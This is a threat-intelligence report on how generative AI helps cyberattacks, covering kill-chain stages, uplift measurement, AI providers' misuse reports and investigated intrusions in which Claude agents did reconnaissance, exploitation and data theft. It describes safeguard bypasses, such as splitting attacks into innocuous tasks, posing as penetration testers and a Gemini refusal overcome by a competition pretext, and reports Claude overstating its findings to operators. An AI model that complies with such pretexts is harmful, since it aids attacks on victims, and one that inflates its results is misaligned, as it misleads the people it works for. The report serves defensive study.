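# How generative AI automates cyberattack skills: target research, code obfuscation and exploitation

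## The stages of a cyberattack and the skills they required

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, disrupt or steal from a computer system without its owner's permission. Security analysts call the person or group behind one a threat actor, which may be a criminal seeking money, a state agency seeking secrets or an activist with a political aim. Most serious attacks take several stages, and the difficult ones used to require someone with the right skills. Generative AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write text and computer code, which make up most of an attack. How much the models change attacks depends on how much skill the work required without them.

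Analysts usually describe an attack as a chain of stages. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, of the defence company Lockheed Martin, set out the best-known version, the "kill chain", in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* in about 2010. They took the name from American military doctrine, and called the model a chain because a defender can stop an attack by blocking any one stage. The seven stages are reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives.

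### One attack, stage by stage

Brackwater Pumps, an invented company, makes industrial pumps and employs 300 people. A small criminal group wants to copy its files and threaten to publish them unless the company pays.

The group starts with reconnaissance, which means gathering information about the target's people, systems and weaknesses. One member reads the company's website, the public profiles of its staff and its job adverts, which tend to name the software the IT department runs, and learns that the finance manager will speak at a trade fair in March. This work takes little technical skill, but it does take hours of reading, often in a foreign language, and some judgement about which detail will make a stranger's message believable. Real attackers work the same way. In March 2009 Lockheed Martin's response team caught an email to five people about committee nominations at an American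 aerospace institute. The sender had used the name of a real employee of the institute, and the attachment displayed a form copied from the institute's website.

The next stage is weaponization, or building the harmful package. A programmer combines a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of a machine, with an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a software flaw to do something the owner did not allow. The package has to work on computers the programmer has never seen and get past their security software. Few members of a criminal group can do this well, and some groups have nobody who can.

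In the delivery stage, the group sends the finance manager a message about the trade fair with the package attached. This is phishing, which means deceiving people by message into giving up access or running harmful software. Phishing requires skill in writing, since one odd phrase can give the sender away. Many attackers now telephone instead, or directly attack a device that faces the internet. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports that 32% of the break-ins the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with an exploit, 11% with voice phishing and only 6% with email phishing.

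When the manager opens the file, the exploitation, installation and command-and-control stages follow within moments if the programmer did the job properly. The exploit runs, the trojan installs itself, and the infected machine contacts a server that the group controls. An attacker then has what Hutchins and colleagues call "hands on the keyboard" inside the company.

The finance manager's laptop holds little of value, so the intruder has to spread from it to other machines, which analysts call lateral movement. The intruder works out how the network fits together, collects passwords and looks for the file server and the backups. This takes a network administrator's skills, but the intruder has to work without documentation and avoid setting off alarms, and a mistake can end the operation. Then the group copies the files out and sends its demand. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went undetected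 for a median of 14 days, and 122 days in espionage cases, which gives some idea of the time available.

### Where the effort went

The best attempt to estimate the cost of these stages is Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated how many days a colleague of median skill would need to repeat thirteen famous attacks without AI. The researchers converted the days to dollars using a salary of $500,000, and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least a tenth of the total effort.

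| Stage | Average share of effort | Average labour cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | $44,800 | 7 |
| Weaponization | 35.9% | $206,700 | 9 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | $15,800 | 4 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | $19,300 | 4 |
| Installation | 3.2% | $8,300 | 2 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | $17,300 | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | $525,000 | 5 |

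If the salary is annual, weaponization equals about five months of one expert's time and reconnaissance about one. The large figure in the last row comes almost entirely from the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020; without it the average falls to $16,500. One or two experts estimated each attack from memory, and the attacks include operations like Stuxnet, the sabotage program that came to light in 2010, whereas nobody would spend five months building a weapon to attack Brackwater Pumps. The ranking is more useful than the dollar amounts. It shows that preparation, which is mostly reading, writing and programming, cost more than the break-in itself.

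### Zero-days and patched flaws

The cost of an exploit depends heavily on the flaw it uses. A zero-day is a flaw that someone attacks before its vendor has issued a fix. Once the fix is out, analysts call the flaw "patched", "known" or "n-day", but it remains dangerous on every machine that lacks the fix. Hutchins and colleagues use "zero-day" more narrowly, for flaws the vendor does not know about. They do not apply it to the flaw behind the March 2009 email, because Adobe had announced that flaw two weeks before the email, though it only issued a fix a week after it.

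Only a small elite could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a research group whose customers included governments. Once a usable flaw had been found, developing a reliable exploit took a median of 22 days, with a range of 1 to 955. The researchers they interviewed said that finding the flaw generally took longer. Estimates of the number of people worldwide who could do this work at the highest level ran from 300 to 3,000. A larger, less skilled group could exploit easy targets, often with off-the-shelf tools or by adapting other people's code. Some interviewees thought that this middle group drove the cybercrime market.

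Brackwater's attackers would almost certainly use a patched flaw, because someone else has usually found it and written an exploit for it already. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, matched 11,079 exploits in a public database to the flaws they used. Of these exploits, 14% appeared before the vendor's fix and half appeared within a month after it. The count is older and covers only published exploits, but it explains why security advice has long begun with installing updates. The skill an attacker needed was often finding an unpatched machine and getting someone else's code to work on it.

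### How defenders recognise an attack

Security software has long relied on signatures, fixed patterns that it matches against files or network traffic. Investigators supplement these with indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as a file's fingerprint or a server's address, that let other defenders recognise a known attack. Hutchins and colleagues sort indicators into three types. Atomic indicators are single facts, such as an email address. Computed indicators derive from data, such as the fingerprint of a file. Behavioural indicators describe a way of working, such as always installing one backdoor first and later replacing it with another.

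The 2009 case shows why this worked. On 23 March the same attackers sent a new lure, with the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup" and a PowerPoint file that exploited a zero-day, a flaw unknown to Microsoft, so no signature for it could have existed. But the attackers connected through an internet address they had used on 4 March, and their backdoor was identical to the earlier one. These repetitions allowed the defenders to stop the attack. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that intruders have to reuse tools and infrastructure to keep intrusions economical, and that this reuse lets defenders detect them.

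Attackers try to evade detection through obfuscation, which means changing the form of code while keeping its function, so that it is harder to recognise or understand. The changed code no longer matches the old fingerprint. Obfuscation also slows down reverse engineering, the work of finding out what a program does without its source code. Obfuscating code by hand is tedious, and a careless change breaks the program. If rewriting code took almost no effort, attackers would have less reason to reuse it, and atomic and computed indicators would become outdated sooner. Behavioural indicators should stay useful for longer, since an intruder with a newly disguised backdoor still has to look for the file server.

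### What machines already did

Much of this was automated long before chatbots existed. The early threats to computer networks were programs that spread by themselves. Scanners search the internet for machines with known weaknesses. Phishing kits supply a ready-made fake login page and send the same message to thousands of people. Hutchins and colleagues assumed that attackers used an automated tool, the "weaponizer", to combine a trojan with an exploit. Polymorphic malware changes its form from one copy to the next, so that a signature for one copy does not match the others.

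Better organisation has also made cybercrime faster. Some groups specialise in breaking in and pass the access on to others, who steal data or encrypt it for ransom. According to Kutscher, the median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes the drop to closer cooperation, with the first group now installing the second group's software during the break-in. SecurityWeek, reporting on the same figures, added that the short gap often reflects an automated process. Neither the cooperation nor the automation described here requires a language model.

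Programmers fixed the older tools' behaviour in advance. A scanner looks for the weaknesses on its list, and a phishing kit sends every target the same lure. People still had to do the work that required reading something unfamiliar and deciding what to do about it, and a generative model could help with that work.

### Three ways to use a model

The simplest use of generative AI is as an assistant. A person asks it to summarise a company, write a letter in good German or fix a broken program, then decides what to do with the answer. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that threat actors were "almost certainly" already using AI to help them research victims, study flaws and develop exploits, deceive people, write basic malware and sort stolen data. Such use leaves records with the company that runs the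 model, but usually none on the victim's network.

Malware can also send requests to a model while it runs and use the replies, for instance as new code. Analysts have captured a few programs that do this. No person takes part in these exchanges, but the malware's author decided beforehand what to ask and when.

An agent is a model connected to tools that plans and carries out several steps without being told each one. It can run a scan, read the result and choose the next command. An attack framework is software that connects one or more agents to hacking tools and runs the stages of an attack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) distinguishes an "advisor" from an "autonomous operator", and places in the second category a 2025 espionage campaign in which Anthropic's model Claude carried out many of the stages itself. This distinction matters more than the number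 of stages in which a model is used, because someone who consults an assistant at all seven stages still has to understand the answers and type the commands, and can attack only as many companies as they have time for.

### What counts as uplift

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would achieve without it. It can take the form of speed (the same attack in less time), scale (more attacks or more victims for the same labour) or depth (attacks that were previously beyond this attacker because the target was too well defended or a stage was too difficult). Rodriguez and colleagues group speed and scale together as "throughput uplift" and call depth "capability uplift". Throughput uplift exposes Brackwater to more attackers of the kind it already had, while capability uplift means that it faces more capable attackers.

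Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, divide the matter up in a way that allows arithmetic. They build the expected yearly damage from one type of attack out of four factors, which in the simplest case just multiply:

damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The damage is $2 million a year. If models double the number of attempts and raise the success rate to 3%, the damage rises to $6 million, although neither change looks large alone. Murray and colleagues call an increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift", a higher chance of success "efficacy uplift", and the ability to attack larger or better defended victims "target uplift". They measure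 each against a baseline with little or no AI.

It is hard to set a baseline for measuring AI's contribution because attackers already have other tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the advantage a model gives over search engines, open documents and ordinary software, and finds that many existing studies lack a control condition. A novice who builds a working phishing page with a chatbot has shown uplift only if the same novice would have failed, or taken longer, with a phishing kit and web searches. Comparing this year's attacks with last year's doesn't isolate AI's effect either, because criminals change other things at the same time, as the 22-second hand-over shows.

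The cleanest remedy is a controlled trial, which one AI developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes as giving one group access to the model, withholding it from another, and comparing what they can do. Not every "uplift study" is such a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses "uplift" for the change in human capability or performance caused by access to AI, but avoids it as a main label for studies because it doesn't specify the design, the quantity measured, or the direction of the effect. The effect can be negative. For example, an attacker who trusts faulty code from a model may lose time because of it.

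### The kinds of evidence

Few people run such trials on real attackers, so most of the evidence comes from other sources, each of which covers a narrower question. AI companies' usage records show which tasks threat actors give a model, but seldom whether the attack went ahead. Investigations of break-ins can establish what a model did in a particular case. Captured malware shows what criminals have built, and laboratory tests of obfuscation show whether rewritten code escapes detection. Experiments with volunteers come closest to measuring uplift itself, but the setting is artificial. Tests in which models look for flaws and exploit them show what a model can do when nobody is defending the system. Counts of attacks and exploited flaws show whether the total has changed, but not why. Only criminal prices and economic models bear on whether cheaper skill would lead to more attacks at all,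 or whether something else, such as collecting the ransom, already limits the number.

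## What AI companies see in their own usage records

When an attacker uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the company that runs it has a record of every prompt and response. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google search these records for misuse, close the accounts they catch and publish some of what they find. Their reports are among the few sources that show what attackers ask a model to do, but outsiders can't check them.

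### How a provider finds an attacker

A single request is rarely enough to identify an attacker, because translating a letter, repairing a program and building a login page are all ordinary work. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI places much of the threat activity it finds in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context, so its investigators look for patterns across many conversations. For example, when OpenAI's models refused to write plainly malicious code for one Russian-speaking malware developer, the developer asked for components that were harmless on their own and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI concluded that one operator was behind several accounts. It had also seen the account holders post evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals.

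Outside information often helps companies interpret their usage records. In another of OpenAI's cases, someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. Google can compare Gemini's records with the break-ins that its subsidiary Mandiant investigates. Anthropic combines automated detection with a team of human investigators.

AI companies can see an attacker's drafts and questions, and sometimes the targets, whereas a victim sees only the finished email or program. MuddyWater, an Iranian state group, asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a series by the Google Threat Intelligence Group, this mistake helped the company disrupt the group's campaign. Usage records also show what attackers don't know, as when a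 suspected Chinese group asked Gemini for help with cloud systems that were evidently new to it.

### What the records miss

Each provider sees only its own service, and attackers use several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes actors who apparently used its models and those of another American lab. A Chinese-language group wrote phishing emails with ChatGPT and asked it what they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not establish whether they went ahead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform".

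Open models leave even less of a trace, because anyone can download one and run it on their own computer, where no AI company records its use. Google found malware of the Russian state group APT28 that sent requests to an open model on the hosting site Hugging Face, but it learned this from the malware itself. In another case, Google's analysts were highly confident that a model had helped a criminal group find a zero-day flaw and write the exploit, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. They did not believe the model was Gemini, according to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026). If they were right, Gemini's records contained nothing about one of the most important cases of the year.

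Nobody knows how many attackers' accounts escape detection. Some attackers use stolen or resold access, which hides their identity. The accounts that providers catch probably overrepresent careless users, such as people who paste in their own server address. Providers also usually can't see what happens to an answer after the user copies it. OpenAI identified Korean-language operators whose activity resembled a known espionage campaign, but found no evidence that they had made the campaign's malware with its models.

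### Two and a half years of reports

Microsoft and OpenAI published the first disclosures on 14 February 2024. They named five state-affiliated groups, from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and OpenAI closed the groups' accounts. The Decoder reported that the groups had researched companies and security tools, translated technical articles, debugged code and drafted phishing content. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes attackers using AI as "another productivity tool" and reports no particularly novel techniques. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) says AI gave attackers "limited, incremental capabilities".

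This assessment held for almost two years. In January 2025 Google found that threat actors were using Gemini mostly for productivity gains. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks, including some involved in scams and propaganda as well as cyberattacks. It said attackers were adding AI to their existing routines, and it found no evidence that its models had given them new offensive capabilities.

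Google's reports began to change in November 2025, when the company announced that attackers had deployed malware that queries an AI model while it runs. In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still reported no breakthrough by state groups that would "fundamentally alter the threat landscape". In May, Google's analysts described a suspected Chinese group using agents to scan a Japanese technology firm and look for flaws. In September, according to CyberInsider, Google reported that a criminal had used several agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours.

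Anthropic reached a similar conclusion the same month. In most of the operations described in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the model carried out or coordinated parts of the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The company claims that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. In November 2026, Google's analysts announced that the threat had reached "Stage 5", according to The Hill (Mancini, 2026). Stage 5 means that AI carries out multiple stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said these attacks use no "groundbreaking methods" but exploit unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale, which is throughput uplift in the previous section's terms.

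Three companies with different users describe the same shift from asking AI for advice to delegating work to it, so the shift is probably real. But the reports are a poor measure of its size because each company chooses which cases to write about. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable ones it found and "aren't typical misuse". The companies also have commercial reasons for what they emphasise. An AI developer may want its model to look harmless or its investigators to look vigilant. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the November findings together with the company's defensive product, Google AI Threat Defense.

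### Target research and lures

Reconnaissance and lure writing appear throughout these reports. One of the groups in the 2024 disclosures tried to locate defence experts in the Asia-Pacific region. By 2026, Google was describing requests for the outside suppliers of large companies and the hierarchy of particular departments, especially finance, security and human resources. One threat actor tried to identify the exact make and model of a high-value target's computer, and asked for photographs of the person with it. A model could do much of a day's reading for someone preparing to attack a company like Brackwater Pumps, although its answers may be wrong and the attacker still has to judge which details matter.

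The lures depend on the same research. The Iranian state group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario likely to get a reply. The North Korean group UNC2970, whose members pose as recruiters, looked up technical job roles and salaries at defence and security companies. The Chinese-language group in OpenAI's October 2025 report wrote polite emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, usually in the name of an academic, a company or a conference. It asked the model to change the tone and use regional vocabulary. This removed clumsy language, a traditional warning sign, but the signatures still contained implausible contact details.

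It is harder to show that such requests led to attacks. The best published link involves UNC6418, a group that Google has not attributed to any country. The group used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses, and shortly afterwards Google saw it send phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Another group, Temp.HEX, gathered information about people in Pakistan. Google saw it attack similar targets in the country, but not those people. It is not known in either case how many people fell for the messages, or whether a search engine would have worked just as well for the attackers.

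### Anthropic's 832 accounts

Case studies can't show how common each use is. The best source for that is the June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues at Anthropic, who analysed 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out banned accounts whose activity they didn't know in enough detail to classify.

For each account, they summarised what the user had done and compared it with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods maintained by the American research organisation MITRE. The catalogue has 14 "tactics", which are an attacker's goals, such as lateral movement, and hundreds of "techniques" for reaching them. The accounts covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques, with 13,873 observations in total. The average was 16.7 observations per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques per account. An observation therefore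 seems to be one technique recorded once for one account, so someone who asked how to disguise a script once would count the same as someone who did it every day.

| What the user sought help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Defence evasion of any kind | 84.4% |
| Malware development | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Obfuscation | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
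| Weakening or disabling defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

The categories overlap, since obfuscation is a form of defence evasion. "Malware development" also includes custom scripts and tools for managing large numbers of online accounts. Even so, most users wanted help preparing and hiding tools, and few wanted help moving through a network they had already entered. Impact, exfiltration, privilege escalation and lateral movement together made up only 8.7% of the observations. Google DeepMind's experts had estimated that building the weapon takes more effort than any other stage, so attackers seem to be using the model where it can save them the most work.

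Part of the pattern may come from the way Anthropic finds accounts. A request for code that evades antivirus software is suspicious in itself, unlike a request to fix an ordinary program. People who asked for help with evasion were therefore more likely to be in the sample, and 84.4% is probably too high for attackers in general. The figure for lateral movement could be too low for attackers who succeed, because many of these users may never have got into a network. Guru and colleagues also treat each account as one actor, although OpenAI's Russian-speaking developer had several accounts.

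The catalogue also has a gap, because it labels each technique but not an agent that links the techniques together and decides what to do next. The operator behind the 2025 espionage campaign used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts that the researchers rated low-risk, so counting techniques would not have shown what made that campaign dangerous.

### Why the risk score adds its parts

Guru and colleagues ranked the accounts by giving each one an "AI Risk Enablement Score" from 0 to 100. The score adds together three parts: the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas instead multiply their factors, because an attack fails if an essential ingredient is missing.

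A simplified example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose each part runs from 0 to 10.

| Account | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist accidentally creates an exploit that spreads by itself | 0 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 17 |
| A criminal builds working malware but has no known victim | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| A petty offender gets a little help and does a little harm | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 9 |

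Multiplication ranks the petty offender first and gives the other two a score of zero. Addition puts the hobbyist's exploit and the criminal's malware at the top, which makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, because a security team would want to know about both before anyone uses them.

Adding the scores has a drawback. A notorious group with a dangerous aim could score 9 for its profile, 9 for potential impact and 0 for the model's contribution. Its total of 18 would be higher than that of any account in the table. The total rates how concerning a case is, but it doesn't measure uplift or, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, predict damage. An account with 60 points is not twice as likely to succeed as one with 30, and the scores can't be used in Murray and colleagues' damage formula.

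The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. The researchers found that lateral movement distinguished high-risk accounts better than any other technique. This is plausible, since someone asking for help inside a victim's network has usually got further than someone asking for a script. But these accounts may be high-risk partly by definition, because an attacker inside a real network has more observed impact, which may raise the score directly.

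### Skill and the rest of the score

The study claims that technical skill is a poor guide to risk. Guru and colleagues removed their rating of each user's skill from the score, then compared that rating with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques had a similar correlation of 0.27. Removing the skill rating also left the ranking almost unchanged, with the same six accounts at the top in the same order.

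For an investigator, a clumsy user among accounts like these may be as worrying as an expert, and it would be a mistake to deal with the experts first. Guru and colleagues also argue that the people who gain most from AI are not necessarily the more skilled ones. The correlation can't establish that, because nobody measured what any of these people could have done without Claude.

The way accounts entered the sample could also weaken the correlation. If investigators look closely only at accounts where the user seems skilled or the possible harm seems serious, the sample will exclude unskilled users with trivial aims. The remaining unskilled users will mostly have serious aims, so skill and harm will look less related in the sample than they are among everyone who misuses the model. Errors in rating skill from chat records would also weaken the correlation. The most skilled attackers may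 be missing from the sample if they avoid detection or run an open model on their own machines.

### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards more dangerous uses without needing more skill themselves, but concede that better detection may explain part of the rise.

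Their main argument for a real change is that the requests themselves shifted. Searching a victim's network for user accounts became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while tool building fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The techniques that grew are ones attackers use after breaking in. But better detection of live intrusions would produce the same shift. The changes are also small compared with the jump in the risk ratings. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, and the most common techniques remained much the same.

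Lateral movement alone can't account for the jump. If each half of the study contained about 416 accounts, a rise of 22.6 percentage points is about 94 accounts, more than the number that used Claude for lateral movement in the whole year. Changes in other activities, such as stealing passwords from compromised machines, must have contributed. If many accounts lie close to the cut-off between low and medium risk, a small general increase in scores could also have moved a large share of them across it.

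The most likely explanation is that both behaviour and detection changed, but nobody can tell from the published figures how much each contributed. Anthropic could find out by running its latest detectors over the records from early 2025 and scoring the results by the same rules. Another weakness is that Anthropic chose the accounts, scored them and published the result itself. To address this, an outside team could score a sample of accounts without knowing their dates.

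Neither check would show what the same attacker would have done without AI, so Anthropic's investigators have to estimate that to judge uplift. OpenAI was also estimating when it wrote in October 2025 that attackers had gained nothing they couldn't have found in public sources. Even if OpenAI was right, its models may still have made the attackers faster.

### Bans, blocking and verified access

The providers' oldest response is to close the account. This interrupts the work and takes little effort, but a banned user can open another account or go to a competitor, and Google has described attackers who register accounts automatically. Providers therefore share technical traces with one another and with the authorities. Anthropic's published findings on a propaganda operation allowed OpenAI to connect it to an actor that OpenAI had banned the year before.

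Providers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they run classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests and answers. Both have trouble judging context. Gemini refused to help one Chinese group find weaknesses in a compromised system, then gave useful information when the group claimed to be in a hacking competition. The same question would have been harmless from a real competitor. Google used the case to strengthen its classifiers and the model, but stricter filters also obstruct students and security staff who ask such questions for good reasons.

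Anthropic separates the two kinds of request. On its most capable models, it blocks requests for clearly prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware, as they come in. For riskier work that both attackers and defenders do, it runs a Cyber Verification Program so that defenders can keep using the models. OpenAI has moved the same way. Its *Security* news page lists an August 2026 post on putting its cyber models "in more trusted hands" and a September post on a programme for "frontline defenders". Verification means judging who is asking rather than each request, which gives attackers a reason to steal verified defenders' accounts.

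The safeguards on the strongest models may already be having an effect. All the cyber cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and says that their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Restricted access may also explain the absence, since Anthropic studied its most capable model's offensive abilities before releasing it to the wider public. Some misuse may also have gone undetected. The recorded attacks all used less capable models, so they do not show what the same people could do with Mythos.

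## Investigated intrusions in which models did part of the work

In a few cases, investigators have described both what the model did in an attack and what happened to the victims. Anthropic and Google published most of these accounts, and Microsoft and US authorities added others in late 2026.

### An extortion campaign in 2025

The earliest well-documented case appeared in Anthropic's August 2025 threat report. A criminal had used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs on the user's computer, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude Code helped with reconnaissance, collected passwords and helped the criminal break into networks. It also analysed stolen financial records to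 work out how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes.

People still directed these operations closely, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published three months later. The intrusions began with compromised VPNs, the connections that let staff reach a company's network from outside.

Brackwater's attackers planned the same kind of crime. Some of the model's work here had little to do with hacking, such as reading companies' accounts to set ransoms. That takes patience and some knowledge of bookkeeping, and the criminal had 17 victims' accounts to read.

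### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a more automated operation, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's label for people who misuse AI.) The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

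The group had built an attack framework around Claude Code. The framework divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude, so that each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also pretended to be security staff testing a client's defences.

A person began each attack by giving Claude a target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for a weakness, wrote an exploit and checked that it would work, then reported its findings and waited for a person to approve the break-in. Once inside, it collected passwords and worked out which systems they gave access to. At one technology company, it also searched the databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence. People decided whether to use the stolen passwords to move between systems in the network and which data to take. Claude kept notes throughout, which let one operator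 take over from another. The group seems to have passed some of its access to other teams.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based the estimate on the number and pattern of requests, which at their peak came several times a second, much faster than anyone can type. It also gives times for two parts of the operation:

| Part of the attack | Claude's time | Operator's time |
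|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the system behind it | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

Even if we compare the operator's longest time with Claude's shortest, the operator accounts for only about 14% of the total time in both rows, which fits the overall estimate. But this percentage measures the amount of work, and the operator's small share included choosing every target and approving every break-in.

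The same figures give a rough idea of how many more targets an operator could handle with Claude. If a person working alone would have needed an hour per target, as Claude did in its fastest case, an operator who spends ten minutes on each target could handle six in that hour. But nobody measured how long a person would have needed, and a skilled intruder with good tools might have been quicker than Claude.

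The operators also had to check Claude's results, because Claude often overstated what it had found. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors may also help explain why so few of the 30 attempts succeeded, but Anthropic doesn't give reasons for the failures.

Most of the group's tools were ordinary open-source programs for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Most of the code the group wrote itself connected Claude to these tools. Other groups could therefore copy the approach without developing new malware, and several did in 2026.

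Several security researchers complained, fairly, that the report gave them little to check. It is 13 pages long, names no victims and lists no indicators of compromise. Defenders therefore couldn't search their own networks for the same intruders, and outside analysts couldn't test the attribution to China or recalculate the 80 to 90%. Anthropic had shared information with the authorities and the affected organisations. A company can usually publish indicators without naming anyone, so the fact that victims often want to stay anonymous doesn't explain why the report has none. Anthropic listed indicators for several of the groups in its September 2026 report.

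### The exploit Google found in May 2026

The zero-day exploit that Google attributed to an AI model in May 2026 has no known victims. Several prominent criminal actors were planning together to attack many systems at once. Their script bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page, but they would still have needed a valid username and password. Google reported the flaw to the tool's developers and believes that finding the exploit early "may have prevented its use".

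The flaw was a mistake in the program's logic. The developer had required the second check but also wrote an exception that undermined it. Traditional testing tools look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, so they tend to miss mistakes like this one, where the program runs exactly as written. Google argues that language models are better at finding such flaws because they can compare what the code does with what its developer evidently intended.

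That makes it plausible that a model found the flaw, but the direct evidence is weaker than Google's "high confidence" suggests. The script's textbook-style comments and invented severity score are good evidence that a model wrote it, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit. If a company holds records from the model the criminals used, those records could settle the question.

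### GTG-20006: espionage against Ukraine and its suppliers

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers campaigns with more extensive documented thefts. A group it calls GTG-20006 spied on Ukrainian and other European governments, military organisations and drone manufacturers. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. This is Microsoft's name for the Russian state hackers whom American officials blame for the SolarWinds campaign.

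Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, including some that the group had only scanned or named in its plans, so the figure is not a count of break-ins. The group scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government bodies alone, so 20 is a loose minimum for the number of targets.

In the confirmed thefts, the group took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. The group compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels in order to reach people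 connected with Ukraine while they travelled.

The group used AI at every stage. Automated workflows researched and registered web addresses, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Another workflow rebuilt malware that security products had detected. The model also ran commands on victims' machines, moved through their networks under the operators' direction and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People intervened mostly to improve the workflows' instructions.

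Microsoft had published its own report on the hotel operation in July 2026. That report helps corroborate the theft because the two companies see different evidence, but Anthropic remains the source for what the model did.

### GTG-50014: data theft for ransom

The criminals Anthropic calls GTG-50014 were less selective. Anthropic suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a loose collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. Most of their intrusions began with stolen credentials. One French-speaking operator ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had mistakenly left in them.

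Much of that search was automation of a kind that existed before chatbots. The agents made more difference after the break-in. An operator gave them a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen credential gave access to or collecting data from a list of targets. The agents examined the system, wrote and ran programs, and tried again until they had finished. According to Anthropic, the operators often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from. In the attack on Brackwater, the intruder needed a network administrator's skills at this stage.

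The best-known figures come from an affiliate who attacked companies to reach their customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work. The affiliate broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 corporate tenants in about 34 hours. An access token shows that a user has already signed in, and a tenant is one organisation's separate area in a cloud service.

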